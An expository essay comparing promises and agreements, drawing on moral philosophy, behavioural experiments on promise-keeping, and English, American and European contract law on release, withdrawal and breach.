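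In one respect, an agreement may be harder to end than the parties' wishes would suggest. Liberman denies that a promisor is free merely because the promisee would release her if asked. She imagines a brother so accommodating that he would let you off any promise, even if you had no excuse and he was relying on you, and holds that you would still have to ask him. The same should hold for an agreement, so Ann and Ben could both want to drop their plan and remain bound by it because each thinks the other is keen. Only Ben has to speak up to release Ann from a promise, but to end an agreement somebody has to raise the subject and everybody has to join in, which may be difficult in a large group.

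### Whether either form gives a stronger reason

A commitment that is hard to escape may still give only a weak reason to act. Suppose Ann has flu on Friday, and Ben won't release her from her commitment to go. Whether she should still go depends on how strong a reason the commitment gives her, and that reason might be stronger if she had promised than if she had agreed.

People ask for a promise on top of an agreement when they want more assurance. This doesn't show that a promise binds more firmly than an agreement, because the other person has then made both. Adding an agreement to a promise also seems to strengthen the commitment. If Ann has promised Ben a lift and they then agree that he will pay for the parking, it becomes worse for her to stay at home. By asking "Do you promise?", Ben also lets Ann know that the lift matters to him, and some of the promise's extra force could come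 from that.

Owens thinks the strength of an obligation comes from the interests it protects, not from its being an obligation. In his example, someone must choose between a promised lunch with a friend and collecting a child waiting for a lift home from school. An obligation will go unmet either way, but nobody suffers much. If he is right, a promise and an agreement that protect the same interests should have the same weight.

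But Owens also thinks that promises protect an interest in having authority over what another person does. A promise gives Ben sole authority over whether Ann has to drive, while an agreement gives him a veto over her leaving the agreement, so the promise might protect slightly more of this interest. The agreement, though, protects Ann from having the arrangement dropped against her will. Neither difference seems likely to settle whether someone with flu should get out of bed.

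Liberman reaches a similar result by asking how important a conflicting reason has to be before it excuses the promisor. She says this "importance threshold" depends on how much the promise matters to the promisee. Suppose you promise to fly across the country for Christa's wedding and then lose your job, so the ticket becomes a serious expense. If Christa is a college friend you haven't spoken to in years and she has invited 200 people, you may stay home. If she is your oldest friend and offended her relatives to make room for you among 50 guests, you probably have to go. The two promises have the same content but differ a good deal in weight.

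The threshold depends on the promisee's interests because promises would otherwise be too easy to escape. If the threshold depended on how much the guests wanted to go, they could excuse themselves from Christa's wedding by losing interest in it. The promisor's interests still affect the strength of the reasons against keeping the promise, since a career opportunity is a stronger reason to miss the wedding for a guest who cares about her career.

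Promises and agreements are both harder to escape when the other person has already done something in return. In one of Liberman's cases, Betsy has promised to collect Anthony from the airport, but unexpected road closures mean that the drive would take her an hour, and Anthony could walk home in 10 or 15 minutes. Betsy may stay at home, though she should warn him and offer him a lift another time. If they had agreed to trade lifts and he had already driven her, she would need a better excuse, and she would have more to make up for if she failed him. Agreements are often exchanges, so they will often be harder to escape for this reason. But if Betsy and Anthony had promised each other lifts and he had already driven her, she would be in the same position.

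Gilbert describes the obligation of an agreement as in a sense absolute, meaning only that it stays in force until the parties rescind the agreement. A stronger reason can still outweigh it, and the same is true of promises. Liberman thinks that even a justified breach normally calls for an explanation or apology. If so, Ann has a reason to ring Ben and ask to be let off when she has flu, and this seems just as true if she only agreed to drive.

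### Coercion as a test

Commitments made under threat lack most of what gives ordinary commitments weight, such as friendship and a fair return. If promises and agreements differed in weight because of their form, the difference might be easier to see in these cases.

Gilbert describes an intruder with a knife who makes Emily agree to sit still while he searches the house. Gilbert thinks Emily has made a genuine agreement but may still have a moral duty to run as soon as he leaves the room. Now suppose the intruder says "Promise me you'll sit still", and she promises. It seems just as clear that she should run, and no clearer that she has wronged him by running, so changing the agreement to a promise has made no difference.

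Philosophers disagree about why Emily may run. Liberman holds that a coerced promise is invalid, so it doesn't create even an obligation that other reasons could outweigh. Gilbert holds that a coerced agreement does create an obligation, but that Emily has excellent reasons to violate it. She believes that coercion affects promises in essentially the same way. Combining Liberman's view of promises with Gilbert's view of agreements would make agreements appear to bind more firmly, but only because the two theories treat coercion differently.

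Gilbert's arguments about agreements do carry over to promises. She argues that "voluntarily" is ambiguous in the claim that coerced agreements are impossible because people can only make agreements voluntarily. If a trickster gets Betty to sign a contract for a house by telling her that he wants her autograph, she hasn't decided to sign a contract. If he points a gun at her, she may well decide to sign, since she would rather buy a house than be shot. In Liberman's case about promising, which resembles the trick, a traveller with a faulty phrasebook says "I promise to buy this" when she means to ask the price, and she hasn't promised anything. Someone who says it at gunpoint knows what she is saying. So not knowing what one is signing or saying prevents both agreements and promises, while a threat leaves the same question open about both.

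Gilbert also argues that people know when they have made an agreement. If coerced agreements were impossible, Emily couldn't know whether she had agreed until she had judged whether the pressure on her amounted to coercion, and making an agreement doesn't seem to require such a delicate moral judgment. Making a promise doesn't seem to require one either. The argument is weaker than it looks, because Emily could know that she had said yes and meant it without knowing whether she was obligated.

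Emily obviously owes the intruder no apology, but Liberman can't rely on this as evidence that Emily had no obligation to him, because Liberman makes an exception to her own rule about apologies. She thinks that a promise to commit murder is valid, though the immorality of murder always outweighs it, and that the promisor owes nothing to a promisee who did wrong by asking for the promise. Gilbert could say the same about the intruder. Her view does have the odd result that Emily's obligation would be very hard to escape, since it would last until the armed intruder agreed to rescind it, yet would give her almost no reason to stay in her chair.

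The test therefore shows no difference between promises and agreements. Whichever theory is right, a threat seems to undermine a promise as much as it undermines an agreement with the same content.

### Five parties and one promisee

If promises and agreements with the same content and stakes have the same weight, any difference in how hard they are to escape depends on how likely it is that the people who can end them will. With only two people, this depends on Ben, but larger groups behave differently.

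Suppose, with invented numbers, that five households on a street agree not to light their wood stoves this winter, and that all five must consent to rescind the agreement. By January, each household has a 0.5 probability of wanting out. Assume that those who want out say so and the others refuse consent.

If the households have unrelated reasons for wanting out, such as a broken boiler in one house and a gift of free logs in another, the chance that all five will want out is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Suppose instead that all five will want out if the price of gas jumps, which has a 50% chance of happening, and none will if it doesn't. The chance of rescission is then 50%. Each household is as likely to want out as before, so nobody could detect the change by asking how committed each one was.

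Suppose the households instead promise Nora, a neighbour with asthma, that they won't light their stoves. She has no stove, and there is a 10% chance that she would release them all. The households are about three times as likely to escape the promise as the agreement when their reasons are unrelated, but only a fifth as likely when one pressure moves them all.

In practice, the households might not know which situation they are in. Let *c* be the chance that one shared pressure moves all five together, and suppose that their reasons are otherwise unrelated. The chance of rescission is then:

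0.5*c* + (1 − *c*)/32

This equals Nora's 10% when *c* is about 0.15. So a modest chance of a shared pressure would make the promise firmer than the agreement, even if the households' reasons are probably unrelated.

Adding households makes it less likely that unrelated reasons will move everyone, but a shared pressure moves twenty households as easily as five. If *c* is 0.2 or more, the agreement will be less firm than the promise to Nora however many households join. With three households or fewer, the promise is firmer whatever the value of *c*, because unrelated reasons alone would lead to rescission at least one time in eight.

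These figures cover only rescission, but a household that wants out might simply light its stove. On Gilbert's earlier view, one lit stove would end the agreement for everyone. If every household that wanted out lit its stove, the agreement would survive only if none of the five wanted out. If their reasons were unrelated, the chance of that would be 1/32, so the agreement would have about a 97% chance of ending, compared with 3% if only rescission could end it. On her later view, the remaining households could decide to carry on. If each household had made its own promise to Nora, one lit stove would leave the other four promises in place.

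The figure for Nora also depends on who she is. Suppose she owns all five houses and pays for their gas. When the price jumps, she too would like the tenants to burn wood, so she may well release them just when they most want her to. The promise has the same form and still doesn't bind her, but it is much easier to escape.

Suppose instead that Nora has a stove and hers is one of the five households in the agreement. She still has asthma, and the probability that she would consent to end the agreement is still only 0.1. Since all five must consent, the probability of rescission is at most 0.1, even if the other four are certain to consent. The agreement is now at least as hard to end as the promise to her was. The households' chance of escape depends much less on whether they promised or agreed than on whether the people who can release them also want the commitment to end.

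## What experiments show about keeping promises and agreements

Even if a promise to Ben and an agreement with him bind Ann equally, she might be more likely to keep one than the other. Economists and psychologists have studied how often people keep their word when nobody can make them, usually by having students play simple games for small sums of money.

How often people keep a commitment does not show how strongly it obliges them. Ann might turn up for nine in ten of the lifts she promises but only six in ten of those she agrees to because she promises only when she is going anyway. People can also feel bound when they aren't, and so keep a promise that a robber forced out of them.

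The experiments are more useful for finding out *why* people keep their word. Ann might drive because she promised Ben and thinks she owes it to him. She might want to avoid the guilt of letting him down when he is expecting her. Or she might be returning a kindness, because Ben drove her last month. These motives usually occur together in ordinary life, so experimenters have to design games that separate them.

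### Promises in a trust game

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) had 230 pairs of participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, play a game once. If player A stayed out, each player got $5. If A came in, player B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing or roll a die. If B rolled, he got $10, and A got $12 unless the die came up one, in which case A got nothing. A wasn't told whether B had rolled, so an A who got nothing couldn't tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled a one. Rolling therefore cost B $4 and didn't improve his reputation.

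In some sessions B could write A a message before A decided. This raised the share of B's who chose to roll from 44% to 67%. In a version that paid each player $7 if A stayed out, the share rose from 25% to 49%. When A wrote to B instead, B's were no more likely to roll than when no one wrote.

Of the B's who wrote that they would roll, 79% did, compared with 33% of those who could have written this and didn't. The gap is partly due to honest people choosing to promise, but that can't explain all of it, since the chance to write raised the overall rate of rolling. Charness and Dufwenberg counted any statement of intent as a promise, but on Klass's narrow definition, some of these B's had only told A their plans.

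Charness and Dufwenberg think that B rolls to avoid guilt. Let *b* be B's estimate of how likely A thinks he is to roll. A roll is worth $10 to her on average, so B thinks she expects 10*b* dollars, and she gets nothing if he doesn't roll. If each dollar of her disappointment costs him *g* dollars' worth of guilt, he rolls when

14 − 10*gb* < 10,

which means when *g* times *b* is more than 0.4. Suppose *g* is 0.6. B then keeps the $14 if he thinks A gives him a 50% chance of rolling, and rolls if he thinks she gives him a 70% chance. On this theory a promise works by raising *b*.

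After the players had chosen, the experimenters asked the B's to guess what chance of a roll the A's who came in had expected. In every version of the game, the B's who rolled gave higher guesses than those who didn't. In the version with a message from B and $5 for staying out, they guessed 73% on average, and the other B's guessed 45%. The theory predicts this, but it would also happen if B's who meant to roll for some other reason assumed that A could anticipate it. Promises also changed the guesses much less than they changed behaviour. B's who had promised guessed 63% on average and rolled 79% of the time, while those who hadn't guessed 55% and rolled 33% of the time. But the measure was rough, because each B guessed about A's in general and not about the A who had read his message.

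Reciprocity explains the results less well. If A comes in because she believes B's promise, she is acting in her own interest, and B has less reason to be grateful to her than if she had trusted him without a promise. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that if B only wanted to repay kindness, he would have less reason to roll after making a promise that A believed.

The main result has held up in at least one replication. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind version, designed to test whether players kept their promises because they wanted to look good to an outsider. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

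It is less clear that promising itself caused the effect in the first experiment. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let B send only a bare promise or nothing, and people then behaved much as they had without messages. So the earlier effect may have depended on what else people wrote, or on the fact that they chose the words themselves. The word "promise" also made little difference in a field experiment where people committed to stamping a postcard and mailing it within a week. Of those who promised, 54% did it, compared with 52% of a group whose commitment left the word out. Nobody in these experiments had asked for a promise, though, so neither result refutes Klass's point about extra assurance.

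### Switching the person on the other end

Promises and expectations rise together in the trust game, so the game can't show which one motivates people. Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separated the two by changing some people's partners after they had promised. The participants, 192 students in Jena, Germany, played eight rounds with a different partner each time.

Each round went as follows:

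1. Two students exchanged short messages on a computer, without knowing which of them would later have the power to decide. Most promised to roll if it fell to them.
2. The computer made one of them the "dictator", who would choose between the same two options as B in the trust game, in euros. The other could only receive.
3. In half of the pairs, the computer replaced the recipient with someone from another pair. It told the dictator about this and let her read the new recipient's earlier conversation. It didn't tell the recipient.
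4. The dictator chose whether to roll.

A recipient who had received a promise would therefore expect a roll whether or not the computer had switched partners, and the dictator knew this. Dictators who had promised rolled 73% of the time for the person they had promised, and 54% of the time for a new partner who had a promise from someone else. If they had only wanted to avoid disappointing people, they should have rolled equally often for both.

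Vanberg's figures count against the possibility that people are just kinder to someone they have been chatting to. Dictators who had made no promise rolled about as often for their original partner (52%) as for a new one (54% or 56%, depending on whether the new partner had received a promise). However, these groups were small, and people who make no promises may be unusual in other ways.

The finding fits the idea of a directed obligation. Suppose Ann promises Ben a lift but finds Carla at the kerb instead, and it was Dan who had promised Carla a lift. Ann doesn't break her word by leaving Carla there. The switch also prevented dictators from keeping their original promises, and most of the effect of having promised seems to have disappeared once they couldn't.

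Vanberg inferred that people care about keeping promises as such. He cautiously treated each of his six sessions as a single observation, so his test was better at confirming a consistent difference than at ruling out a small one. Dictators thought that switched partners expected slightly less of them, and with six observations it is hard to be confident that this gap was only chance. Having promised still mattered in regressions that controlled for those beliefs. But in the same regressions, dictators who thought their partners expected more were more likely to roll, so he did not show that expectations are irrelevant.

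### Expectations that the promisor has raised

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, used an unreliable random device to vary what promisors thought promisees expected, and this significantly changed what the promisors did. They conclude that promisors behave more generously because they dislike disappointing people.

This result can be reconciled with Vanberg's, because his switched dictators faced expectations that someone else's promise had raised. Ederer and Stremitzer propose that guilt is conditional, meaning that people mind disappointing an expectation only if their own promise created it. People with this kind of guilt would behave as Vanberg's dictators did. Scanlon's theory similarly limits the duty to expectations that the promisor deliberately produced.

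So the partner switch can distinguish people's concern for promises from their general dislike of letting others down, but not from guilt about disappointing expectations they raised themselves. To separate those two, an experiment needs promisees who don't expect the promise to be kept. If only guilt about expectations mattered, promisors would have little reason to perform. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) reports evidence of several motives. People felt a duty to keep a promise whatever the promisee expected. They also cared about the promisee's expectations, and cared more when a promise had created them.

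If these findings are right, Ann will feel some motivation to drive Ben even when he no longer expects her to, and more when he is relying on her.

### One-way promises and mutual ones

Vanberg's participants could write back and forth, and either might end up as the dictator. Many must have been saying, in effect, "I'll roll if you will", which sounds more like an agreement than a promise, whereas in Charness and Dufwenberg's game only B had anything to promise.

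In May 2019, researchers in Rome tested whether this mattered by running the partner switch in the original trust game with 226 students. B could send one short message, and A couldn't reply. The table shows the results from the two cities when the person deciding had made a promise. "Belief" is how strongly that person thought the partner expected a roll, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who the partner was | Jena: rolled | Jena: belief | Rome: rolled | Rome: belief |
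|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person they had promised | 73% | 80 | 74% | 70 |
| Someone else, who had received a promise | 54% | 76 | 70% | 67 |
| Someone else, who had received no promise | 52% | 62 | 59% | 54 |

In Jena, promisors' behaviour depended on whether their partner was the person they had promised. In Rome, promisors were almost as ready to honour a stranger's promise as their own, and significantly less willing to roll for someone who had received no promise. They responded to their partners' expectations, even those they had not created. This result fits poorly with both Vanberg's explanation and conditional guilt.

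The researchers in Rome suggest that the two experiments tested different motives. People might keep an informal agreement because they made it, and keep a one-way promise because the other person is counting on it. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that agreements bind people more firmly than promises do, since a motive that depends on expectations disappears when the other person stops expecting anything.

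But the games differed in more than the messages. In Rome the partner had already taken a risk by entering the game, whereas in Jena the recipient had only talked. Players in Jena might also have wondered what the other person would have done in their place. A fairer test would use the same game throughout and vary only whether one person promises or both do.

In separate work on mutual promises, Ederer and Stremitzer found that promisors did not reward people who explicitly promised something in return, though they punished those who explicitly refused to. When both sides could promise, people made more promises as time went on, but they were no more likely to keep them. If an agreement is just an exchange of promises, this is evidence that agreeing affects behavior little more than promising does. Gilbert would deny that the work tests agreements, because she thinks two people can exchange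 promises without having agreed on anything. Experimenters comparing promises with agreements have to take a side in that dispute when they write the instructions.

### Handshakes and binding pledges

Other researchers have studied agreements without comparing them with promises. In *Norms and Contracting*, Kessler and Leider (2012) let people make simple contracts before playing one of four games. A contract could include a "handshake", an unenforceable agreement to do whatever was best for the pair. The most effective contract always included one, and in three of the games a handshake alone did at least as well as any other contract. It worked particularly well in games where each player gained more from doing their part if the other did too.

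They explain this by saying that a contract sets the norms of a relationship and that people dislike violating them. This differs from guilt about disappointing someone's expectations, and from a duty to a particular person, because someone might keep to a norm without feeling that she owes it to anybody. *A Meeting of the Minds* compared these explanations by asking people what others would think appropriate and using the answers to predict what players did. Taking the norms into account significantly improved the predictions.

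The same paper estimated how much keeping an agreement was worth to players, as a share of their total earnings. The figure was about 10% in a game where two players each decide how much to give the other, and more than 120% in a Bertrand game, where sellers compete by undercutting each other's prices. So even psychologically, agreements seem to have no single weight. That fits the view, which Owens and Liberman share in different forms, that a commitment's strength depends on what it protects.

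Experimenters can make a pledge enforceable, whereas a handshake leaves people free to cheat. In *The Effects of Communication and Commitment in a Public-Goods Social Dilemma*, Chen and Komorita (1994) studied pledges that bound people to different degrees. According to Kurzban et al. (2001), participants first pledged a fraction of their money and then played a public-goods game. In such a game, each member of a group does best by keeping his own money, but they all do better if everyone contributes.

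How tightly a pledge binds affects what we can learn from a contribution. A payment is evidence that someone keeps his word only if he could have broken his pledge. If he had no choice, it shows only what he was willing to pledge, which may be less because he knew he couldn't back out. Someone who fears being the only contributor has good reason not to bind himself alone. A pledge that binds the whole group would remove that fear, and Chen (1995) later wrote a dissertation on such pledges, *The group-based binding pledge as a solution to public goods problems*.

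However, people don't always cooperate more when they can bind themselves. In *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, strangers could make public statements before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game with the same conflict between private and shared interests. They played repeatedly, with no fixed end. The researchers were surprised to find that players cooperated less when they could publicly commit to their actions.

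### When keeping a promise costs more

In most of these games, the cost of keeping a promise is fixed in advance. Krupka, Leider and Jiang (2021) made it uncertain in *Renegotiation Behavior and Promise-keeping Norms*. In their version of the trust game, A decided whether to come in and B decided whether to promise to roll at the same time, so B couldn't use a promise to persuade A to come in. Even so, 82% of B's promised to roll. Chance then determined whether rolling would cost B nothing, $3 or $6.

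In the basic version of the game, about 90% of the B's who had promised to roll did so when it was free, but only 42% did when it cost $3 and 43% when it cost $6. The groups were small, with only 47 B's in this version, but a $3 cost seems to have been enough to make more than half of those who promised break their word to an anonymous stranger.

It would be rash to apply such figures to firms, which might keep their word either more or less often than students do. A firm that regrets a commitment may have millions at stake, and the managers who decide whether to keep it may not have made it. They may feel no guilt, or feel that their duty to the owners comes first. But firms usually have reputations and continuing business relationships, which experimenters remove on purpose to isolate other motives.

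Krupka and colleagues also come closer than the other experimenters to studying release. In a second version of the game, B's who faced a cost got an unexpected chance to ask A to share it. If rolling cost B $6, for example, he could ask for terms that halved his cost and reduced A's chance of winning $10 from five in six to one in two. If A refused, the old terms still applied. Asking couldn't lose B any money, but 45% of B's didn't ask when the cost was $6, and 68% didn't when it was $3. About half of the A's who were asked refused.

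B was more likely to roll when A had accepted his request for new terms. He may have felt more strongly bound, but acceptance had also made rolling cheaper. The participants' opinions are more informative. Krupka and colleagues paid them to predict how socially appropriate others would think it was to roll or not to roll, on a scale from −1 to 1. When B had promised and faced a $6 cost, the gap between the two ratings was 1.07 if he hadn't asked for new terms, 1.37 if A had accepted his request, and 0.46 if she had refused.

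These participants thought that breaking a promise was less bad once the promisee had refused to make it easier to keep, which is odd if a refusal leaves the promise exactly as it was. They may have thought that A's refusal was unfair and gave B some excuse without releasing him.

A could still only keep the old terms or accept new ones that made B's promise less demanding. She could not release him from it entirely. Experiments in which A can let B off are hard to find, so there is little evidence on whether people release others when they can, or whether those they release then feel free of the obligation.

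## How contract law handles release and withdrawal

Experimenters have seldom let one person release another from a commitment, but courts often have to decide whether someone has done so. They also have to decide when a person may withdraw from a bargain without anyone's consent. In English and American law, the answers depend largely on what stage the bargain has reached.

### Offers and acceptance

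Suppose Ann offers on Monday to drive Ben to the airport if he pays for the parking. She can withdraw the offer on Tuesday, even if she told him he had until Wednesday to decide, as long as she lets him know before he accepts. In the English case *Dickinson v Dodds* (1876), Dodds offered to sell Dickinson some property and wrote that the offer would stay open until nine o'clock on Friday morning. On Thursday Dickinson heard that Dodds was selling to someone else. He tried to accept before the deadline, but the Court of Appeal held that he was too late. Dodds's promise to keep the offer open didn't bind him, because Dickinson had given nothing in return for it.

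Morally, Dodds seems to have broken his word, because he had promised to wait until Friday and only Dickinson could release him. So the law gives people who make offers a power to withdraw that promisors don't have. They lose that power when the offer is accepted. After that, neither party can withdraw alone, even if neither has yet done anything or spent any money because of the contract.

Some offers invite an act instead of a promise. If Ann offers Ben £200 to paint her fence, he accepts by finishing the job, so under the basic rule she could withdraw when he had one panel left. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, Ann can't revoke her offer once Ben starts painting, although he can still stop. Their arrangement is then one-sided in the same way as a promise.

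### Why courts refuse to enforce a bare promise

Dickinson had not given consideration, his side of the exchange that most contracts require. Ben's promise to pay for the parking counts as consideration, even before he pays. It needn't be worth as much as the lift, and in English law a peppercorn would do. But if Ann promises Ben a lift and he only thanks her, a court will ordinarily not enforce her promise.

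One defence of the rule is that it helps courts identify the promises people want to be enforceable. The legal scholars Gamage and Kedem describe this defence but think the doctrine still lacks a sound justification. If courts want to honour people's intentions, it is odd that they refuse to enforce a promise made for nothing in return when the promisor clearly meant it to be binding. In *Contract as Commodified Promise*, Encarnacion proposes that such an intention should make a promise presumptively enforceable, a rule he says would contradict current doctrine in most American jurisdictions.

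Another defence rests on what people have gained or lost. Open Casebook's *Grounds for Enforcement* considers a borrower's promise to repay a loan. The promise may serve mainly as evidence that he received a benefit and of when he was to return it, while the benefit is the reason for making him pay. On this view, courts can ignore Ann's bare promise because she has received nothing and Ben has lost nothing. But the same is true of Ann and Ben's contract in the minute after they sign it, and courts do enforce the contract.

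Bare promises can become enforceable in several ways. In England, Ann could make hers in a deed, a document identified in its text as a deed, which she signs before a witness and delivers. Ben would not have to pay anything or even accept the promise. The older equivalent was a wax seal, which many American states no longer recognise for this purpose.

In America, Ben might also succeed if he had relied on the promise, for instance by throwing away a train ticket. Under section 90 of the Restatement, a promise can bind if the promisee foreseeably relied on it and was left worse off, and it would be unjust not to enforce it. Klass gives the example of *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, in which reporters had promised a source confidentiality. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that they had made no contract, because they hadn't intended to be legally bound, but that the source might still have a claim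 based on reliance. English courts, by contrast, generally let people use reliance only to defend against a claim.

American law also makes an exception when a merchant offers to buy or sell goods and states in a signed document that the offer will stay open. The merchant can't revoke this "firm offer" for the stated time, up to three months, even if nobody has paid to keep it open. The rule wouldn't have helped Dickinson, who was trying to buy real estate, not goods.

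Scottish courts enforce unilateral promises without consideration or acceptance. A private person who promises something for nothing generally has to do so in writing, but someone acting in the course of business doesn't. A Scottish seller who promises to keep an offer open until Friday therefore has to keep it open. English courts would enforce the same promise if it were in a deed, so the two systems differ mainly in how much the promisor must do to make a one-sided promise binding.

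### Ending a contract, together or after a breach

Most contracts end when everyone has performed, but Ann and Ben could also agree to drop theirs before then. The Restatement calls this an agreement of rescission. English lawyers often call it discharge by agreement and use "rescission" for undoing a contract that someone obtained by, for example, lying. As long as Ann still has to drive and Ben still has to pay, each gives up a claim against the other in return for being released, and this exchange supplies the consideration.

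The parties can also arrange an exit in advance, for example by letting either cancel with a day's notice. But a party who keeps complete freedom to change their mind has promised nothing. Lawyers call this an illusory promise. Bagchi's *Contract and the Problem of Fickle People* (2018) gives the example of someone who promises to pick you up unless she decides you are not worth the trouble.

If Ben doesn't pay on Thursday, Ann's right to refuse to drive depends on what they agreed and how serious his failure is. Under English law, she can refuse if they made punctual payment a condition of the contract, or if the breach deprives her of substantially the whole benefit of the contract. Under American law, she can refuse if his failure is "material". If he pays an hour late, she will probably still have to drive.

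Even a serious breach doesn't end the contract automatically. Ann can choose to end it, or keep it going and claim what Ben owes her. This is close to Gilbert's later view that a breach makes a joint commitment voidable. It also avoids the difficulty with her earlier view, because the housemate who forgets to cook can't use his own failure to escape the rota.

An innocent party who rejects a cancellation can sometimes perform the contract anyway and claim the full price. In *White and Carter v McGregor*, a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided in 1961, a garage ordered three years of advertising on litter bins and cancelled the order the same day. The advertising firm ignored the cancellation, displayed the advertisements and recovered the full price. The judges were divided, and later English courts have limited the decision to cases where the innocent party can perform without the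 other's help and has a legitimate interest in doing so. American courts take the opposite approach. When a county in North Carolina cancelled a bridge in the 1920s and the builder kept working, a federal court held that the county was in breach but did not have to pay for work done after the cancellation.

### Whether a creditor can release a debtor alone

Suppose Ben has already paid for the parking, and on Wednesday he texts Ann not to worry about Friday's lift. Only Ann still owes anything, so she gives up nothing in return for his release. The text would end her duty if she had merely promised him a lift, but under an English contract the text alone would not be enough, because a release also needs consideration unless it is made by deed.

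The English rule can be harsh on debtors. In *Foakes v Beer* (1884), Mrs Beer agreed that if Dr Foakes paid off a judgment debt in instalments, she would take no further action against him. He paid the whole sum, and she then claimed interest on it. The House of Lords awarded it to her because he had given her nothing for her promise beyond money he already owed. A debtor who has relied on such a promise may now have a defence. India's Contract Act, unlike the English rule, allows a promisee to give up all or part of the performance.

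*Release* (Kleinschmidt 2012) compares the rules across Europe. The drafters of the German Civil Code required a contract for release, arguing that people should undo an obligation in the way they created it. The idea goes back to Roman law, under which people could create a debt by a formal question and answer and cancel it by another, in which the creditor acknowledged a payment he hadn't received. But the argument doesn't fit every obligation. If a woman negligently breaks her neighbour's window, she owes him money without any agreement, so it is hard to see why he should need her agreement to release her.

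In each of the legal systems below, Ben wants to release Ann for nothing.

| Legal system | What Ben must do | What Ann must do |
|---|---|---|
| England | Sign a deed | Nothing |
| Germany, Switzerland, the Netherlands | Offer to release her | Accept, though her silence will usually count |
| Italy | Declare that he releases her | Nothing, but she may reject the release |
| Scotland, Spain, the Nordic countries | Declare that he releases her | Nothing |

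The Austrian code is unclear on whether release requires a contract, but most Austrian lawyers read it as requiring one. The French code long left the question unsettled, until a 2016 reform defined release as a contract.

Because silence counts as acceptance, the German and Italian rules differ little in practice. Under both, Ben can release Ann without hearing from her, unless she objects. Gilbert's Joe, who insisted on returning his friend's book after she told him to keep it, would therefore have more support in these legal systems than among most philosophers. The usual argument for his position is an old maxim that nobody should have a benefit forced on them. Kleinschmidt reports that German critics think debtors don't need this protection. They see the real problem as stopping a creditor from going back on a release, which a one-sided declaration would do if the law made it binding.

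Courts are stricter about what the creditor says. In many countries they won't find a release unless the creditor's intention is unmistakable. In France, Italy and Spain, however, they presume a release if the creditor hands back the debtor's promissory note. Courts also distinguish a release from a promise not to sue, which leaves the debt in place and only gives the debtor a defence that may be temporary.

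### When somebody else gains a say

If Ann contracts with Ben to drive his daughter to the airport, the two might later want to cancel without asking the daughter. English law once let them, and the daughter couldn't have sued for the lift anyway, because she wasn't a party to the contract. The Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 changed both rules. The daughter can now enforce a term if the contract says she may. She can also enforce a term meant to benefit her, unless it appears that Ann and Ben didn't want her to have that right.

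Under the Act, Ann and Ben lose the power to cancel or change the daughter's entitlement without her consent when any of these things happens:

- she tells Ann that she assents to the term;
- she relies on the term and Ann knows it;
- she relies on the term and Ann could reasonably have foreseen that she would.

The American Restatement has a similar rule. The parties can generally change the term until the beneficiary justifiably relies on it, sues on it, or assents to it at either party's request. A change takes effect if they notify her of it before she does any of these things.

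So two people who could have ended a contract by themselves on Monday may need a third person's consent by Wednesday. The parties can also settle the matter in the contract. In England they can reserve the power to cancel without the daughter's consent, and in America they can make her right unalterable from the start. These rules can give the beneficiary a say, which Hart did not do in his case of the aged mother, where only the son who had received the promise could release his friend. But they don't protect everyone who would gain from the contract. An aunt who was hoping to see the daughter can't enforce it, and her assent would make no difference.

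### Paying instead of performing

If Ann doesn't turn up, Ben's usual remedy is money. American courts order a party to perform only in special circumstances, such as the sale of something unique. Neither American nor English courts will normally order anyone to carry out a personal service like driving. Ben can claim the extra £45 that his £60 taxi cost him. But if he could easily have called the taxi and instead stayed at home and missed a valuable meeting abroad, he can't recover that loss from Ann. Even if no taxi was available, she doesn't have to pay for the meeting unless that kind of loss was foreseeable when they made the contract. American courts usually won't award him anything for his distress or legal fees, or make Ann pay extra as punishment.

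These limits allow what economists call efficient breach. Suppose that on Thursday night Carla offers Ann £100 to drive her somewhere else. If Ann accepts and pays Ben his £45, she is £55 better off, and Ben is no worse off than if she had driven him. Carla gets a lift that she values at £100 or more. If courts fined Ann for breaking the contract, she might refuse Carla and the gain would be lost.

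Ann could also have asked Ben to release her. He might have agreed for any sum between £45 and £100, which would have produced the same total gain and given him a share of it. So the gain alone doesn't justify letting Ann leave without his consent. The economist's case must rest on the trouble and delay of bargaining, or on the risk that Ben would hold out for too much. In effect, the damages rule lets Ann leave by paying an amount set by a court rather than one Ben has agreed to.

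Shiffrin, in *The Divergence of Contract and Promise* (2007), objects that promises don't work this way. Morally, Ann has to drive, and she can't pay Ben instead unless he agrees. If she breaks her word for no good reason, she would normally have to find him a taxi herself. Shiffrin also thinks that if foreseeability should limit what Ann owes at all, the limit should depend on what she could foresee when she chose to break her promise, not when she made it. Shiffrin thinks the existing rule fits the idea that a contract merely sets a price for breaking it.

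She thinks a decent person should be able to obey the law, understand the reasons for it and accept them, without giving up her moral convictions. She doesn't conclude that the law should enforce promises as such. Contract law passes the first part of this test, because it never forces anyone to break a promise, but the reasons given for it can be hard to accept. Some defenders of efficient breach say that people do nothing wrong if they break a contract and pay full compensation, which nobody who takes promises seriously could believe. Others concede that the breach may be wrong but say that the purpose of contract law is only economic gain. A decent person can accept this more easily, though she might still wonder why a law made in her name should make it cheaper to do wrong.

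Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested a way to deny the conflict. He wrote in 1897 that a duty to keep a contract is just a prediction that you must pay damages if you don't keep it. Perhaps Ann only promised to drive *or pay*, and she keeps her promise by paying. Shiffrin replies that if Ann neither drives nor pays, she has broken even this promise, and the court will still only make her pay the damages. And if Ann said she solemnly promised to drive, but added that she might not if something better came along and that Ben mustn't think badly of her for it, she wouldn't have promised to drive at all.

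Other parts of the law also count against Holmes. Shiffrin mentions a 1938 Privy Council decision that an executor never has a duty to break an enforceable contract, however profitable the breach, because breaking a contract is unlawful. If Carla knows about Ann's contract with Ben when she offers Ann the £100, Ben may also be able to sue Carla for persuading Ann to break it. That would make little sense if Ann were choosing between two ways of keeping the contract.

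Klass doubts that the remedies mean what Shiffrin takes them to mean. A court that awards Ben the value of the lift might be recognising that Ann ought to have driven, even though it won't make her do it. The foreseeability rule could be meant to encourage people to mention unusual risks before they sign. He thinks the effect of such rules on people's morals is an empirical question that nobody can settle by reasoning alone.

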